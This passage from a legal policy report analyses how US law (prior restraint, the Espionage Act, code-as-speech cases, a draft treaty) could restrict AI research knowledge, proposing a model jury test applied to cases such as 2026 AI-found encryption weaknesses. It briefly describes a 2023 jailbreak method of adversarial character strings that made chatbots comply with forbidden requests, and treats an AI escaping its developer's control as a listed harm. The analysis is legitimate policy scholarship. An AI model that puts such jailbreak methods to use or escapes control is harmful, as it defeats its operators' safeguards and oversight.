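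But White warned the newspapers that they might still face prosecution. The government's failure to justify a prior restraint, he wrote, "does not measure its constitutional entitlement to a conviction". The definition of defence information in Gorin's case covered much more than information threatening grave and irreparable injury. In 1917, he noted, Congress dropped an Espionage Act clause that would have let the President forbid the publication of defence information in wartime, but the clause's opponents still expected editors to face trial if they printed such things as troop movements.

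The government never prosecuted either paper, so no court has tested White's warning on a newspaper. If he was right, a jury could convict an author for publishing something that no judge would have blocked beforehand.

### Mark and Scher's argument

Mark and Scher apply this law to classifying AI research and to requiring developers to get a licence before they release a model. They first ask whether the First Amendment covers AI, and conclude that it probably protects training algorithms, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. Engineers write and discuss these algorithms in Python, a programming language that people can read, and universities teach many of the techniques.

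They think it probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers are instructions for a machine rather than information for a person. They compare a model to a skyscraper. The government may regulate the building's lifts and fire exits, even though its plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function, unlike a lift's, is to produce expression.

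Mark and Scher argue that if research is protected speech, classifying it would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would need hard evidence that met Stewart's standard. In September 2025, they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. They therefore advise against blanket bans on research. They consider licensing easier to defend, because courts accept licensing schemes that have clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and that require the government to justify refusals.

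They are right about classification if it means an official ordering a researcher not to publish her own work, but their conclusion does not extend to criminal statutes. The Supreme Court's definition of a prior restraint, which they quote in a footnote, covers orders that forbid a communication in advance. A statute that describes a crime in general terms for a jury to apply contains no such order, though fear of prosecution may silence just as many people. A jury test would therefore avoid the presumption against prior restraints, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. A law that forbids speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary.

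Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to authorise either policy. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since 2024 judges have stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its powers. President Biden based part of his 2023 order on AI on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for defence, not to restrict research. The argument is sound, but Mark and Scher go slightly too far in saying that no agency has any such power, because the Commerce Department already controls some unpublished technology. A court might well demand a new statute, though, before letting the department remove the exemption for published research.

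Even with a statute, an agency would be slow to update its rules, whereas a general phrase applied by a jury needs no such updating. Mark and Scher say the White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with a month or two of public comment in between. Approval of the forms companies use to report to the agency can take up to 208 days. They want Congress to waive most of these steps, but that would also remove outsiders' main chance to object to a badly drawn definition.

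### Source code, weights and files for printing guns

The first part of Mark and Scher's argument depends mainly on a dispute about encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" any of them. He and the department exchanged letters for a long time without establishing what the rules covered. After he sued, the department dropped the licence requirement for the paper but not for the code or the instructions.

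Programmers write and read source code as text, and another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Fletcher, writing for two of the three appeal judges in May 1999, held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine directly. She answered that a functional element does not by itself remove constitutional protection, and that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too.

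Her example matters more now that a programmer can describe a training method to an AI model in plain English and receive working code. A law that restricted code but not prose would therefore achieve little. Restricting the prose would be even harder to defend than restricting the code, because Fletcher thought Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the heart of the First Amendment.

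Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the same court denied protection. But Fletcher gave no opinion on object code, because the case did not involve any. Her ruling is also not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held for another appeals court that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation would materially reduce them. The rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without applying this standard. The standard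 is easier to meet than Stewart's, but the government would still struggle to meet it for a training algorithm that foreign laboratories were about to publish, because silencing one author would not reduce the harm.

The closest recent case to a release of weights involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment covers code only if the person claiming its protection shows that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. The company lost because it had listed its types of file without explaining what they expressed, and had declined a chance to add detail. Krause also held that the statute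 was not too vague, because a jury can decide as a matter of fact whether a file can make a printer produce a gun.

*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal commentary, calls the need to show expressive use a "new obstacle" for people who share code. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) noted that the Third Circuit's ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files also improved technology companies' chances, since it accepted that some code is speech. The court refused in April to reconsider the ruling (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to settle what it called a split between the appeals courts. Edwards (2026) reported in September that the Court had told New Jersey to respond.

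Under Krause's test, whether weights are protected would depend on why someone shared them. A company that posts a model so that customers can run it is in much the same position as Defense Distributed. A scientist who posts a small model so that others can check her findings has a better claim to protection, and Fletcher had already observed that running code helps with peer review. Mark and Scher are therefore probably right about most commercial releases, but their conclusion is too general. The test would also make a poor safety rule, because the reason for sharing a file doesn't change how dangerous it is.

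Weights could still be regulated even if they count as speech. In 2001 an appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech when programmers exchanged it, but upheld the law against distributing it because the law was aimed at what the program did. Krause discusses that decision in detail. Legislators could justify a restriction on weights in the same way, but a restriction on papers about training would be aimed at their content.

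### Teaching a known enemy and publishing to everyone

Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for speech that might cause harm in the future. An American group wanted to teach law and peaceful conflict resolution to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which the government had designated terrorist organisations. Federal law made it a crime to give such organisations "material support". The Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to this teaching, reasoning that even peaceful help could free an organisation's resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that a dangerous model released to everyone would similarly give violent people resources they lacked. They think judges would accept this argument more readily for biological weapons than for loss of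 control over AI.

*Holder* supports them less than they suggest. The majority stressed that the law covered only support given to, or coordinated with, groups the speaker knew to be terrorist organisations, and that people remained free to speak and write independently. A researcher who posts a paper is not coordinating with such a group. The case would be a strong precedent for punishing someone who coached a terrorist group in using a hacking model, but a weak one for punishing someone who published the model's training method. It also concerned a criminal law, not a licensing requirement or an order against publication. The Humanitarian Law Project had sued in advance to find out whether its plans were legal.

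### People who promised secrecy and people who did not

In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon. He had signed an agreement to show the agency anything he wrote about its work, but did not submit the manuscript. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take his profits because he had broken the agreement and abused a position of trust, so no court had to decide whether anything in the book was dangerous.

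Fredrick Vopper, a radio host, had made no such promise. He broadcast a telephone call between two teachers' union leaders that someone else had illegally recorded. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected him from having to pay damages, because he had taken no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. The Court left open whether it would rule the same way on trade secrets. Krause points out that a conversation about a public dispute is at the core of what the First Amendment protects, and refuses to read the case as protecting every kind of information.

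A researcher who discovers a training method herself has a better claim than Vopper in one respect, because nobody broke the law to obtain it. Unlike Snepp, she has promised the government nothing. Her claim is weaker in another respect, because a technical method gives readers an ability and may contribute little to public debate. Congress has made it a crime to teach people how to build bombs or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends someone to use the knowledge for a violent federal crime, or teaches a particular person she knows intends to do so. That law can apply to someone's own invention, but it does not cover a researcher who publishes to the world without that intent.

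Prosecuting her for disclosing her own work would therefore go beyond all of these precedents. Punishing disclosure afterwards is much easier to defend in court than a prior restraint when the defendant is an employee who leaked, but the difference is much smaller when she created the knowledge herself, because the law would still have to pass strict scrutiny.

The government could bind more people to secrecy by requiring confidentiality agreements from researchers who want federal grants, time on government computers or access to official test results. The agreements would specify exactly when researchers had to ask permission to publish. Researchers who refused to sign would remain free to publish, and they might include the people the government was most worried about.

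### Ways to get an answer before publishing

Bernstein, Junger, Defense Distributed and the Humanitarian Law Project all sued without waiting to be prosecuted. A judge in such a case can rule on whether a law is constitutional, but probably wouldn't decide whether a particular draft falls under a general phrase that Congress has left to juries. These cases are also slow. Defense Distributed first sued in July 2018 and lost its appeal in February 2026.

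An official opinion is much quicker. Junger asked the Commerce Department on 12 June 1997 whether its rules covered his programs, and Martin records that it replied on 4 July. It said that four of the five programs needed a licence, and that he could export a chapter of his textbook in print but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The reply was precise enough for him to challenge.

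The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, shows how to combine such opinions with a jury trial. A company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which has 30 days to respond. If the department approves, a court must presume the deal is lawful unless the prosecution proves otherwise. An AI law could go further and make approval a complete defence for an author who had described her work honestly.

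Disapproval should have less effect. The author would still be free to publish and let a jury decide, although few people would take the risk. The Supreme Court recognised that official warnings can amount to censorship in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), when it ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court distinguished this from genuine advice to people who want to obey the law, so an opinion that the author had requested would be easier to defend than an unsolicited letter. The trial judge would also have to stop jurors from treating the opinion as proof that the paper was dangerous, as judges already must with classification markings.

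Voluntary review works best when authors and journals share the government's concern. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the National Security Agency before publication. George Davida, a member who had received a patent secrecy order three years earlier, dissented. In December 2011 federal advisers asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two studies in which biologists had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The advisers had no power to stop publication, but the journals waited and published the papers the following May and June, after the advisers had changed their minds. Congress could combine voluntary review with a jury test by protecting any author who submitted a paper and received no objection by a fixed deadline.

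Scher proposes compulsory review as one way to enforce a halt in frontier AI research. Researchers in high-risk fields would register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. Registration would prevent accidental violations and leave little excuse for people who evaded it. Scher suggests using automated classifiers to speed up review, but concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. A classifier could clear a harmless paper within minutes. If it flagged a paper, a person would have to explain why, because courts would not accept a refusal based on a score that nobody could interpret.

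Compulsory review of this kind is a licensing scheme, and the leading case on the limits of such schemes concerns film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. As Fletcher summarises the ruling, any restraint must last only a short, specified time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified. Judges have since disagreed about whether the last requirement applies to every licence.

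The encryption rules in Bernstein's case gave officials 90 days to decide on an application, but the limit stopped applying if they referred it to the President. No court could review a refusal. Fletcher added that court review would have meant little, because officials had almost unlimited discretion. A licence that officials could refuse whenever research seemed "dangerous" would have the same fault. In 1971 the Supreme Court read a customs law on obscene imports as giving the government 14 days to go to court and the court another 60 to decide. An AI scheme with those deadlines could delay a disputed paper for more than ten weeks.

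Licensing is the hardest of these devices to combine with a jury test. If the crime is publishing without a licence, jurors decide only whether the author had one, because an official or a judge has already decided whether the content is dangerous. Licensing makes more sense for weights than for papers because only a few developers release leading models, they usually prepare each release for weeks, and weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection.

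An advance opinion on a paper would interfere less with publication. Even a three-week wait could deprive an AI researcher of credit for a discovery, but the agency could issue a dated receipt to prove who had the idea first. It would also have to protect the drafts, since a collection of papers whose authors suspected they were dangerous would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

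## A draft test for AI capability knowledge, applied to six cases

An agency that reviews papers before publication needs a definition of restricted knowledge as much as a jury does. The fullest definition so far is Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

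### Article VIII of the draft treaty

The article restricts five kinds of research:

- improvements to the methods of creating frontier models (broadly, the most advanced ones) that would make models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- methods of training a model across scattered computers or on ordinary consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
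- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body called the Research Controls division would classify all of this work as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prevent banned research altogether, and could not help anyone else do it through funding, teaching or publication. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries, and could change the definition and the line between controlled and banned work as conditions changed. Scher, one of the draft's four authors, still left the boundary open in the 2026 paper on enforcement.

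The restrictions are worded broadly, although the drafters describe them as "narrowly targeted". They cover a technique that only makes a frontier model cheaper for a hospital to run, and their limits on research into other kinds of AI would include logic programs for timetabling trains. None of the five categories depends on whether the work is dangerous or secret, or on what the researcher intends. This breadth makes some sense for a halt, because nobody can tell which improvement will lead to superintelligence, and the division could approve harmless work when researchers asked.

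Article VIII would make a poor criminal law. Researchers could not know whether their work was controlled or banned until the division had classified it, and the division could later reclassify it. The treaty also binds governments, not individuals, so Congress would have to write its own offence. An American court might well refuse to let an international body redefine a federal crime. Article VIII does have one advantage over the harm test in espionage law, which is that experts can measure whether a method makes training more efficient and would disagree about that much less than about whether it is dangerous.

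California took the opposite approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which defines harms rather than research topics. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Information a model outputs does not count if people could find substantially similar information elsewhere. SB 53 requires large developers to report on such risks. It does not forbid anyone to share knowledge, but a legislature could use its definition in a law that did.

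### A model jury instruction

The instruction below is this report's own construction, and no court or legislature has adopted it. It assumes that Congress has told an agency to publish a list of dangerous capabilities. The list might include making weapons that could kill large numbers of people, breaking encryption in wide use, attacking the computer networks of power stations or hospitals, and helping an AI system escape its operators' control. The judge would tell the jurors that they may convict only if the prosecution has proved all of the following beyond reasonable doubt:

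1. Listed capability. The information helps someone to build, obtain or use a capability that was on the agency's published list on the day of the disclosure.
2. Detail. The information was specific enough for a person with ordinary training in the field to carry out a step towards that capability that the person could not otherwise have carried out.
3. Secrecy. The holder, whether a government, a company or an individual, was taking reasonable care to keep the information secret and had not agreed to the disclosure.
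4. No equivalent. Nothing that would serve the same purpose was already public, and a competent specialist could not have worked it out within 30 days from public sources and publicly available AI models.
5. Serious harm. The disclosure made it substantially more likely that someone would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a way that the prosecution has described. A general saving of time or money is not enough.
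6. Knowledge. The defendant knew all of these facts. It is not enough that the defendant ought to have known them.

The judge would also tell jurors that a warning label from a company or an official is evidence of danger, but that they need not accept it. A person who told only the government, or people who could fix the weakness, would not be guilty.

The secrecy element departs from courts' usual reading of section 793 because the holder need not be the government. It also protects anyone who publishes her own discovery, since she is the holder and has agreed to the disclosure. Without that protection, the law would punish researchers for publishing their own ideas and would have to survive strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. However, a company could also lawfully publish the weights of a dangerous model, so Congress would have to deal with such releases separately, perhaps through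 licences.

Two parts of the draft remain vague. The figures for deaths and damage set how bad the harm must be, but jurors would still have to decide how much extra risk counts as "substantially more likely". Nobody can strictly know that a disclosure will make a future attack more likely, so in practice the prosecution would have to prove that the defendant believed it would.

A jury would probably reach these findings in six cases:

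| Case | Listed capability | Detail | Secrecy | No equivalent | Serious harm | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper on training efficiency | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Unpublished training algorithm, leaked | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Rarely | Perhaps |
| Stolen weights of a leading model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If tests show it | Usually |
| Leaked dangerous-capability score | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
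| Safety paper that reveals a capability | Perhaps | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Weaknesses in encryption, leaked by an employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | For now | Probably | Yes |

### Training methods, published and secret

In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, a way of organising one of a language model's main calculations so that chips spend less time moving data. Developers throughout the industry have adopted it because it speeds up training. If prosecutors charged the authors under the draft test, they could easily prove the detail element, because the authors released working code. They might also show that nothing equivalent was public beforehand. But the secrecy element would fail because the authors were publishing their own work. Faster training helps with every use of AI and isn't specific to any listed capability. No witness could describe how the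 paper would lead to fifty deaths, so prosecutors could not prove that the authors knew of such a danger.

People who want to halt AI progress would call this acquittal a serious failure, because a widely used method may do more for frontier AI than any theft. Article VIII of the treaty, which is meant to stop progress, would restrict such a paper as an improvement in efficiency. The draft test is meant to prevent particular harms. Congress could add "more capable general-purpose AI" to the list, but it would also have to drop the harm element, and the result would be close to Article VIII.

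Suppose an engineer changes jobs and describes her old employer's unpublished training algorithm to her new employer. Secrecy is easy to prove. One sentence might provide enough detail if it confirms that a known idea works at full scale, which saves the new employer an expensive experiment. But if the algorithm only makes training cheaper, the case fails on listed capability and harm, just as it would for a published paper. The engineer could still be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets, as Ding was. The result would be different if the method trained models to find and exploit software flaws, because jurors could connect that to attacks on hospitals without much speculation.

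The difficult cases lie between these two. A method that improves a model's ability to write software also improves its ability to attack software, and the jury would have to decide whether the improved ability to attack was a specific result of the method or one of many side effects. The draft test narrows this question, but the jury would still have to answer it.

### Barnett's finding and limits on computing power

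Legislators probably could not avoid these arguments by restricting only the results of large experiments. The best evidence is a 2025 estimate by Peter Barnett, another of the treaty's drafters, that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher puts the equivalent total at around 10^21 operations, which eight H100s working at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform in about four days.

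Those numbers fall well below the limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Developers would need approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and could not exceed 10^24. A researcher could therefore have developed about half of the innovations with half the chips allowed outside monitored facilities and a tenth of the operations allowed without approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

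Barnett's estimate counts innovations without weighing their importance, so the half that needed less computing may account for much less than half of the progress. It also covers only ideas that two successful models adopted, so it cannot show how many equally promising small experiments failed. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. A computing threshold could therefore reasonably define secret knowledge about what works at scale, but it would do little to separate dangerous ideas from harmless ones.

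The finding also complicates the draft's requirement that no specialist could have worked out an equivalent within 30 days. If a small laboratory could have discovered the method that quickly, jurors should acquit. But a short algorithm looks obvious once an expert has explained it, and patent judges have long warned of this kind of hindsight when deciding whether an invention was obvious. The prosecution could hire specialists who had not seen the method and give them a month to find it. Their failure would be fairly good evidence for the prosecution, but success would be weaker evidence for the defence, because they would know from the assignment that there was something to find.

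As public AI models improve, they will help specialists work out more within 30 days. The draft would then protect less and less of today's knowledge, and no official would have to remove entries from the list.

### Stolen weights

An employee who copies a leading model's weights and gives them to a foreign company could hardly contest secrecy or detail, since the recipient needs only chips and standard software to run the file. The main dispute would be about equivalents, which experts could test by comparing the stolen model with the best one that anyone can download. If the stolen model was a year old, downloadable models might have caught up, in which case the jury should acquit. The employee would still be liable under trade secret law if the weights had commercial value.

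The harm element would depend on tests of the model's abilities, and the knowledge element on whether the thief had heard about them. He might say that he wanted a good programming assistant and never thought about viruses. Leading companies publish safety reports on their models, so an employee would find this claim hard to maintain if his employer had publicly described the model's dangers. If the company had never tested the model, the prosecution would have much less evidence.

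A thief might also pass on only part of the file. A model usually won't run with only half its weights, so the detail element would not be met, and prosecutors would have to charge him with an attempt.

### Test results and safety papers

Suppose an employee tells a journalist that an unreleased model broke into a simulated hospital network in eight out of ten attempts. Readers learn that the model is dangerous but not how to break into a hospital network, so the detail element fails. A foreign intelligence service could use the score to decide which model to steal, which is a risk of acquitting the employee. But a conviction would be worse, because a company could then use the criminal law to hide evidence that its product was unsafe.

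The full test report might lead to a different result, because it could include the attack code that the model wrote, which a reader could run against a real hospital. The prosecution would have to charge the employee with disclosing the pages that contain the code and prove every element for those pages. If it charged the report as a whole, jurors might convict because the score alarmed them.

The safety paper is one that Andy Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. They showed how to generate strings of odd-looking characters that made several leading chatbots comply with forbidden requests when a user added them to the prompt. They had shared early results with the main companies, and they released their code. The draft test would protect them because they published their own findings. Even without that protection, harm would have been hard to prove, since most of what a 2023 chatbot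 could reveal was already online.

If someone first published the same method today, against a model able to help design a virus, a jury could find serious harm even if the paper were identical. Under the draft, the jury assesses harm as of the day of disclosure, so later models could not make the 2023 publication an offence. Repeating the method would not be an offence either, because it is already public.

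Suppose instead that a company's employee discovers such a method at work and posts it online against her employer's wishes. The secrecy element is now met, and her case depends on harm. The draft would protect her if she had told only the people who could repair the weakness. She might reply that companies often ignore a private warning until it becomes public. By convention, software security researchers give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing a flaw. Congress could write the same period into the law. That rule would work well for a flaw that a company can repair, but badly for published weights, because the developer cannot update the copies.

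### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in encryption

In 2026 AI companies made a discovery that nearly everyone agreed they should keep secret, at least for a while. They had published similar work before. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use.

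*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google also privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the agency also wanted to confine further research to a small team working closely with it.

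The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that American companies had disclosed them and that they affected "some cryptography currently in use". The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own press release that day, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, was more alarming. In it, the NSA called the discoveries, together with future quantum computers, a "significant threat", and warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. The agency urged the operators of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics.

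Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

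The NSA has since disputed part of this account. On 8 December it said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026), so its statement is compatible with VandeHei's report that the administration had earlier requested one.

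### The draft test and the encryption findings

Suppose an employee of one of the companies posted the full method online. Any sensible list would include breaking widely used encryption, and a complete method would contain enough detail. The companies' precautions would prove secrecy and help to prove that the employee knew how sensitive the work was.

Jurors could probably understand the evidence, depending on the kind of attack. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. Experts must check a subtler result, such as the attack on AES, even when a computer has verified the proof, because the theorem may not mean what its authors think. A prosecutor could demonstrate a complete attack by unlocking a message in front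 of the jury, but he would have to rely on experts if the attack were a mathematical shortcut that still needed a vast amount of computing power.

That uncertainty also affects the estimate of harm. If an attack would take an adversary years of computing, owners might replace their encryption before it succeeded. If thieves could soon read bank traffic, the damage could plausibly reach a billion dollars. Messages that an adversary has already stored will remain exposed whatever their owners do now.

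The requirement that no equivalent be available is the least stable part of the case. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third with a similar model could probably find them too. A specialist limited to public models probably could not, because the discoveries came from unreleased ones. Once a company released such a model, the model's safeguards might be all that stopped any competent specialist from repeating the work. A company's commercial decision could therefore make lawful a leak that would have been a crime three months earlier, even though the leaker had no part in that decision.

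Hints are also a problem. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to identify the weakness. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods the NSA had flagged in its guidance that the attack might work against common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. These curves are used for encryption across the internet. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, reported that a source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense of the word. The NSA did not say in the guidance that any of the listed methods had failed (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

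Under the draft, Schneier's source would not be guilty, because the name of a curve does not let anybody carry out a step of the attack. This is good for the many organisations that had to decide what to replace first. But the name would also tell a foreign laboratory with a powerful model which curve to target, and might save it months. Requiring less detail for guilt would cover the hint, but also much of the advice that the government gave the public.

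### Whether section 798 or 793 could reach them

Section 798 fits the subject well because it covers classified information about the nature or use of any cipher "of the United States or any foreign government". Governments rely on many of the same public methods as everyone else. A defence lawyer could argue that a cipher does not belong to the United States just because a federal office uses it. The word "any" helps the prosecution, but no court seems to have decided the point for a public standard.

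The prosecution would also have to prove that an agency had specifically designated the information for limited distribution. No such designation is public. The NSA can classify its own analysis of the weaknesses, so an official who leaked that analysis could be guilty. But Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. That seems to exclude the companies' research notes, because a company that reports a discovery gives the government a copy and keeps the original.

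The rules that the NSA is reportedly considering could change this. The Straits Times lists required security clearances for sensitive AI-driven cryptography, limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses, and early NSA access to any significant finding. If researchers held clearances and did this work under government contracts, the results could be government information from the start, and section 798 could then apply to the company's own staff. A clearance requirement alone would not necessarily have that effect.

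Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA had known about the weaknesses for years. There is no public evidence either way. If the NSA had known and had designated them as secret, the companies would have rediscovered classified information, much as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis. Section 798 contains no exception for independent discovery. A researcher who knew nothing of the earlier work could not knowingly disclose classified information by publishing her own. If an official told her about it before she published, she would lose that defence, so the government could in effect stop her from publishing by briefing her. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, since nobody had entrusted her with the secret.

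Section 793 requires no designation, but the information must normally be a secret of the United States government. The prosecution would have a better argument on that point here than in most AI cases, because the companies reported their findings to officials and discussed with them what to reveal. In Heine's case, Judge Hand stressed that no authority had suggested withholding anything, whereas here the government reportedly asked for a pause. The information is plainly connected with defence, and the December statements would give an employee reason to believe that it could help a foreign nation.

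The prosecution would still have to prove that the recipient was "not entitled to receive" the information. In ordinary leak cases, courts look to the classification rules to decide who is entitled. Those rules do not govern a company's unclassified discovery, and the company can normally tell whomever it likes. Section 793 would therefore be a weak basis for prosecuting a company that decided to publish. It might reach an employee who passed the method to a foreign government, although section 794 would be the more natural charge. The draft would not punish the company either, but it would make clear that the employee's leak was a crime.

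### How many harmless papers a test would catch

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous papers are rare. As an invented example, suppose that researchers publish 50,000 AI papers a year, 50 of which are dangerous, and that a reviewer catches 95 per cent of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The reviewer would flag about 48 dangerous papers and 1,000 harmless ones, and would miss two or three dangerous papers. The reviewer would judge about 98 per cent of all papers correctly, but more than 95 per cent of the flagged papers would be harmless.

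Whether this is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a short conversation with an expert, 21 unnecessary conversations for each dangerous paper is a modest burden. If each flagged author had to wait three weeks, the delays to harmless papers would total nearly 58 years. If a flag led to prosecution, the scheme would be intolerable. The benefit is also uncertain, because stopping a dangerous paper achieves little if a foreign laboratory publishes the same result a month later.

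The result also depends on how many papers are dangerous, which nobody knows. If there were 500 dangerous papers instead of 50, about a third of the flagged papers would be dangerous. People who think almost any progress in AI brings catastrophe closer would put the number of dangerous papers above 500 and would consider few of the flags mistakes. Much of the disagreement about restricting research is about this number, and training reviewers better could not resolve it.

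A published list would help by removing most papers before review. If it excluded 45,000 harmless papers and no dangerous ones, and the reviewer's error rate stayed the same, the reviewer would wrongly flag about 99 papers instead of 1,000. Both assumptions are generous. A real list would exclude some dangerous papers, and the reviewer would probably make more mistakes on the remaining harmless papers because they would be the ones most like dangerous papers.

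Very few of these papers would reach a jury. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt would protect most innocent authors from conviction, but they could still be investigated, face legal bills or decide not to publish.

### A jury alone, a list alone, or both

Congress could rely on a general phrase and a jury, as in section 793. This helps when technology changes quickly. An agency writing a list in 2020 would probably not have thought of methods for removing a chatbot's safeguards, but under a general phrase a prosecutor could have charged someone with leaking one as soon as it became dangerous. The jury also has no institutional interest in secrecy. A general phrase works best against employees who secretly pass on something they know their employer is guarding, because they seldom need a list to know they are doing wrong. It works worst for a scientist who wants to obey the law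 but cannot find out what it forbids.

If the law relied on a list alone, an agency would write the entries and rule on doubtful items, and jurors would decide only whether the defendant had knowingly shared something the agency had restricted. Researchers could find out before publishing whether an item was restricted, and everyone would get the same answer. Officials with technical training would also understand most items better than a jury. A list suits model weights especially well, because there is rarely any doubt about which model a file contains.

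Its success would depend heavily on the agency. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so it may gain from keeping a weakness secret even when repairing it would benefit the public. A list also gives notice only if officials publish it. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The companies presumably know why, but others cannot learn from their experience.

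The draft instruction combines the two. An agency publishes the list in advance, and a jury later decides whether the item fits an entry and whether the other elements are met. The government must persuade both the agency and the jury, and a researcher whose work is clearly outside the list can ignore the law. A 2014 American policy on dangerous biology had a similar structure. It applied to institutions that received federal research money, and it listed 15 germs and toxins and seven types of experimental result. Work that matched both lists went to an institutional review, which judged whether it was of concern. The reviewers were scientists and administrators, they acted before publication, and their judgment could not send anyone to prison, so the policy is better evidence for the list than for the jury.

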